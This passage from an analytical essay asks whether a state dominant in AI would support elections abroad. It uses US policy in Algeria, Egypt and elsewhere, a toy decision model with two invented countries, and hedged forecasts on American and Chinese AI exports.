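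American support for democracy was much weaker in the Middle East and North Africa. In December 1991 the Islamic Salvation Front finished far ahead in the first round of Algeria's parliamentary election. The army canceled the second round in January, and Washington barely protested. An American official later said that the United States did not support "one person, one vote, one time." The fear that Islamists would abolish elections was not absurd, but it was used to justify the army's immediate cancellation of this one. The civil war that followed killed perhaps 150,000 people.

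Egypt received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid under Hosni Mubarak. In 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said in Cairo that the United States had pursued stability at the expense of democracy in the region for 60 years and had achieved neither. Her pressure for democracy faded after the Muslim Brotherhood won about a fifth of the seats in Egypt's parliament and Hamas won the Palestinian election. In 2013 the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the country's first freely elected president. American law requires most aid to stop after a military coup, so the Obama administration declined to say whether there had been one. It held back some weapons, then released them in 2015.

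Saudi Arabia faced even less pressure. It holds no national elections, but it had oil, bought American arms and, until 2003, hosted American forces.

These exceptions show that a country could remain important to Washington after the Soviet threat disappeared. The United States still cared about oil, Israel's security and the Suez Canal, and it expected Arab voters to choose governments it disliked. It promoted democracy most where it had the least to lose. Terrorism then became the new enemy. Washington had imposed sanctions on Pakistan after General Pervez Musharraf's 1999 coup, but lifted them in 2001, when it needed his help in Afghanistan.

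E-International Relations argues that the rise of Russia and China put pro-Western autocrats in a stronger position than they had during either the Cold War or the years of American supremacy. They could now turn to powers that did not criticize them. If the United States were dominant, they would lose that option, which is probably the best reason to expect it to support democracy more.

But the lack of a rival did not make the United States use force less. Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft counted 392 American military interventions between 1776 and 2019, including threats and displays of force, according to Responsible Statecraft. Half took place after 1949 and more than a quarter after the Cold War. That is at least 3.4 a year after 1990, up from at most about 2.4 a year in the previous four decades. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US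 military intervention*, found that the increase was statistically significant after they allowed for earlier interventions and other likely causes. Some of these interventions, including the one in Haiti, served democratic ends.

This evidence comes from one country in one period, and communism's loss of appeal made foreign voters look friendlier just as the Soviet Union disappeared. A state dominant in AI might also be far stronger than the United States was in 1995. The period supports the limited prediction that losing a rival makes a democratic power more willing both to promote elections and to intervene.

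### Two invented countries, with and without a rival

Under the rule from the earlier cases, a power backs elections when *p* (the chance of a friendly elected government) plus *d* (the extra risk it accepts for democracy) is greater than *q* (the chance of a lasting, friendly strongman). The size of *d* depends on *V*, the value the power places on another country having free elections, and *L*, its loss if that country's government is unfriendly. Elections are the better choice when *V* is greater than (*q* − *p*) × *L*. This is the same as *p* + *V*/*L* being greater than *q*, so *d* equals *V*/*L*. A rival makes *L* larger, because an unfriendly government might join the other side, and a larger *L* makes *d* smaller.

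Suppose a large republic has a *V* of 12, and that *L* is 100 with a rival and 25 without one. It deals with two countries. Orsa is a friendly dictatorship where *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.6. Lenn is a democracy that often criticizes the republic, so *p* is 0.3, and an ambitious general there has a *q* of 0.7. Changing either government costs 20 with today's methods and 4 with powerful AI. The republic acts only if its gain is greater than the cost.

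| Situation | Gain from elections in Orsa | Gain from a coup in Lenn | What the republic does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, cost 20 | −18 | 28 | Keeps Orsa's dictator, overthrows Lenn's government |
| No rival, cost 20 | 4.5 | −2 | Leaves both alone |
| No rival, cost 4 | 4.5 | −2 | Presses for elections in Orsa, leaves Lenn alone |
| No rival, cost 4, *q* of 0.99 in both | 2.25 | 5.25 | Keeps Orsa's dictator, overthrows Lenn's government |

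The first three rows are encouraging. Without a rival, the republic leaves Lenn alone, and once intervention takes few resources, it also promotes elections in Orsa. But if AI also makes strongmen almost certain to stay in power and remain loyal, the republic returns to its Cold War choices, even though it values democracy as much as before. Strongmen could be that loyal if the republic supplied the AI that kept them in power and could switch it off.

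A second republic that places no value on democracy (*V* = 0) would never press for elections in Orsa. It would overthrow Lenn's government in every row except the one with no rival and a cost of 20. The difference between the two republics would therefore show only when the cost of intervention is low.

The numbers are invented, and different ones would move the points at which the decisions change. They still suggest watching whether a dominant state gives friendly rulers powerful tools for surveillance and policing, because doing so would weaken the state's own future reasons to support elections.

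### Forecasts that could be wrong

These percentages are rough judgments. The forecasts for the next few years do not require any state to become dominant, and they will be easier to check.

For the United States:

- Through the end of 2030, no published American agreement or license for AI chips in the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia will require elections, the release of political prisoners or looser censorship (90 percent).
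- In the same period, Washington will publicly refuse or suspend advanced AI exports to at least one more government because of its ties to China (80 percent).
- If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, the new administration will increase spending on democracy programs abroad within two years (85 percent), but will keep supplying the Emirati data centers (80 percent).
- If the United States became dominant in AI, then over the next ten years more governments would lose access to its best AI for defying it on security or trade than for canceling elections (80 percent). It would also press small, poor dictatorships to hold elections more often than it does now (65 percent), but would not make Saudi Arabia hold a competitive national election (80 percent).

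For China:

- Through the end of 2030, no published Chinese agreement on AI will require the other country to adopt one-party rule (95 percent).
- In the same period, no strong evidence will emerge that China organized a coup after 2025 in a country that does not border it (90 percent).
- If China became dominant in AI, it would bring Taiwan under its control within ten years (85 percent) and make most governments restrict Chinese exiles' political activity (70 percent). It would leave competitive elections in place in most of the democracies outside Asia (70 percent), but would help remove at least one foreign government that defied it (65 percent).

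If an American president required Abu Dhabi to free dissidents in order to get chips, that would be good evidence for Amodei's hopes. If a dominant United States forced elections on its friends as readily as on its enemies, Panickssery's reading of American history would look much more plausible than the four steps. If a dominant China made distant countries adopt party rule, that would show that its leaders had always wanted to spread their system, or had come to want it once they could.
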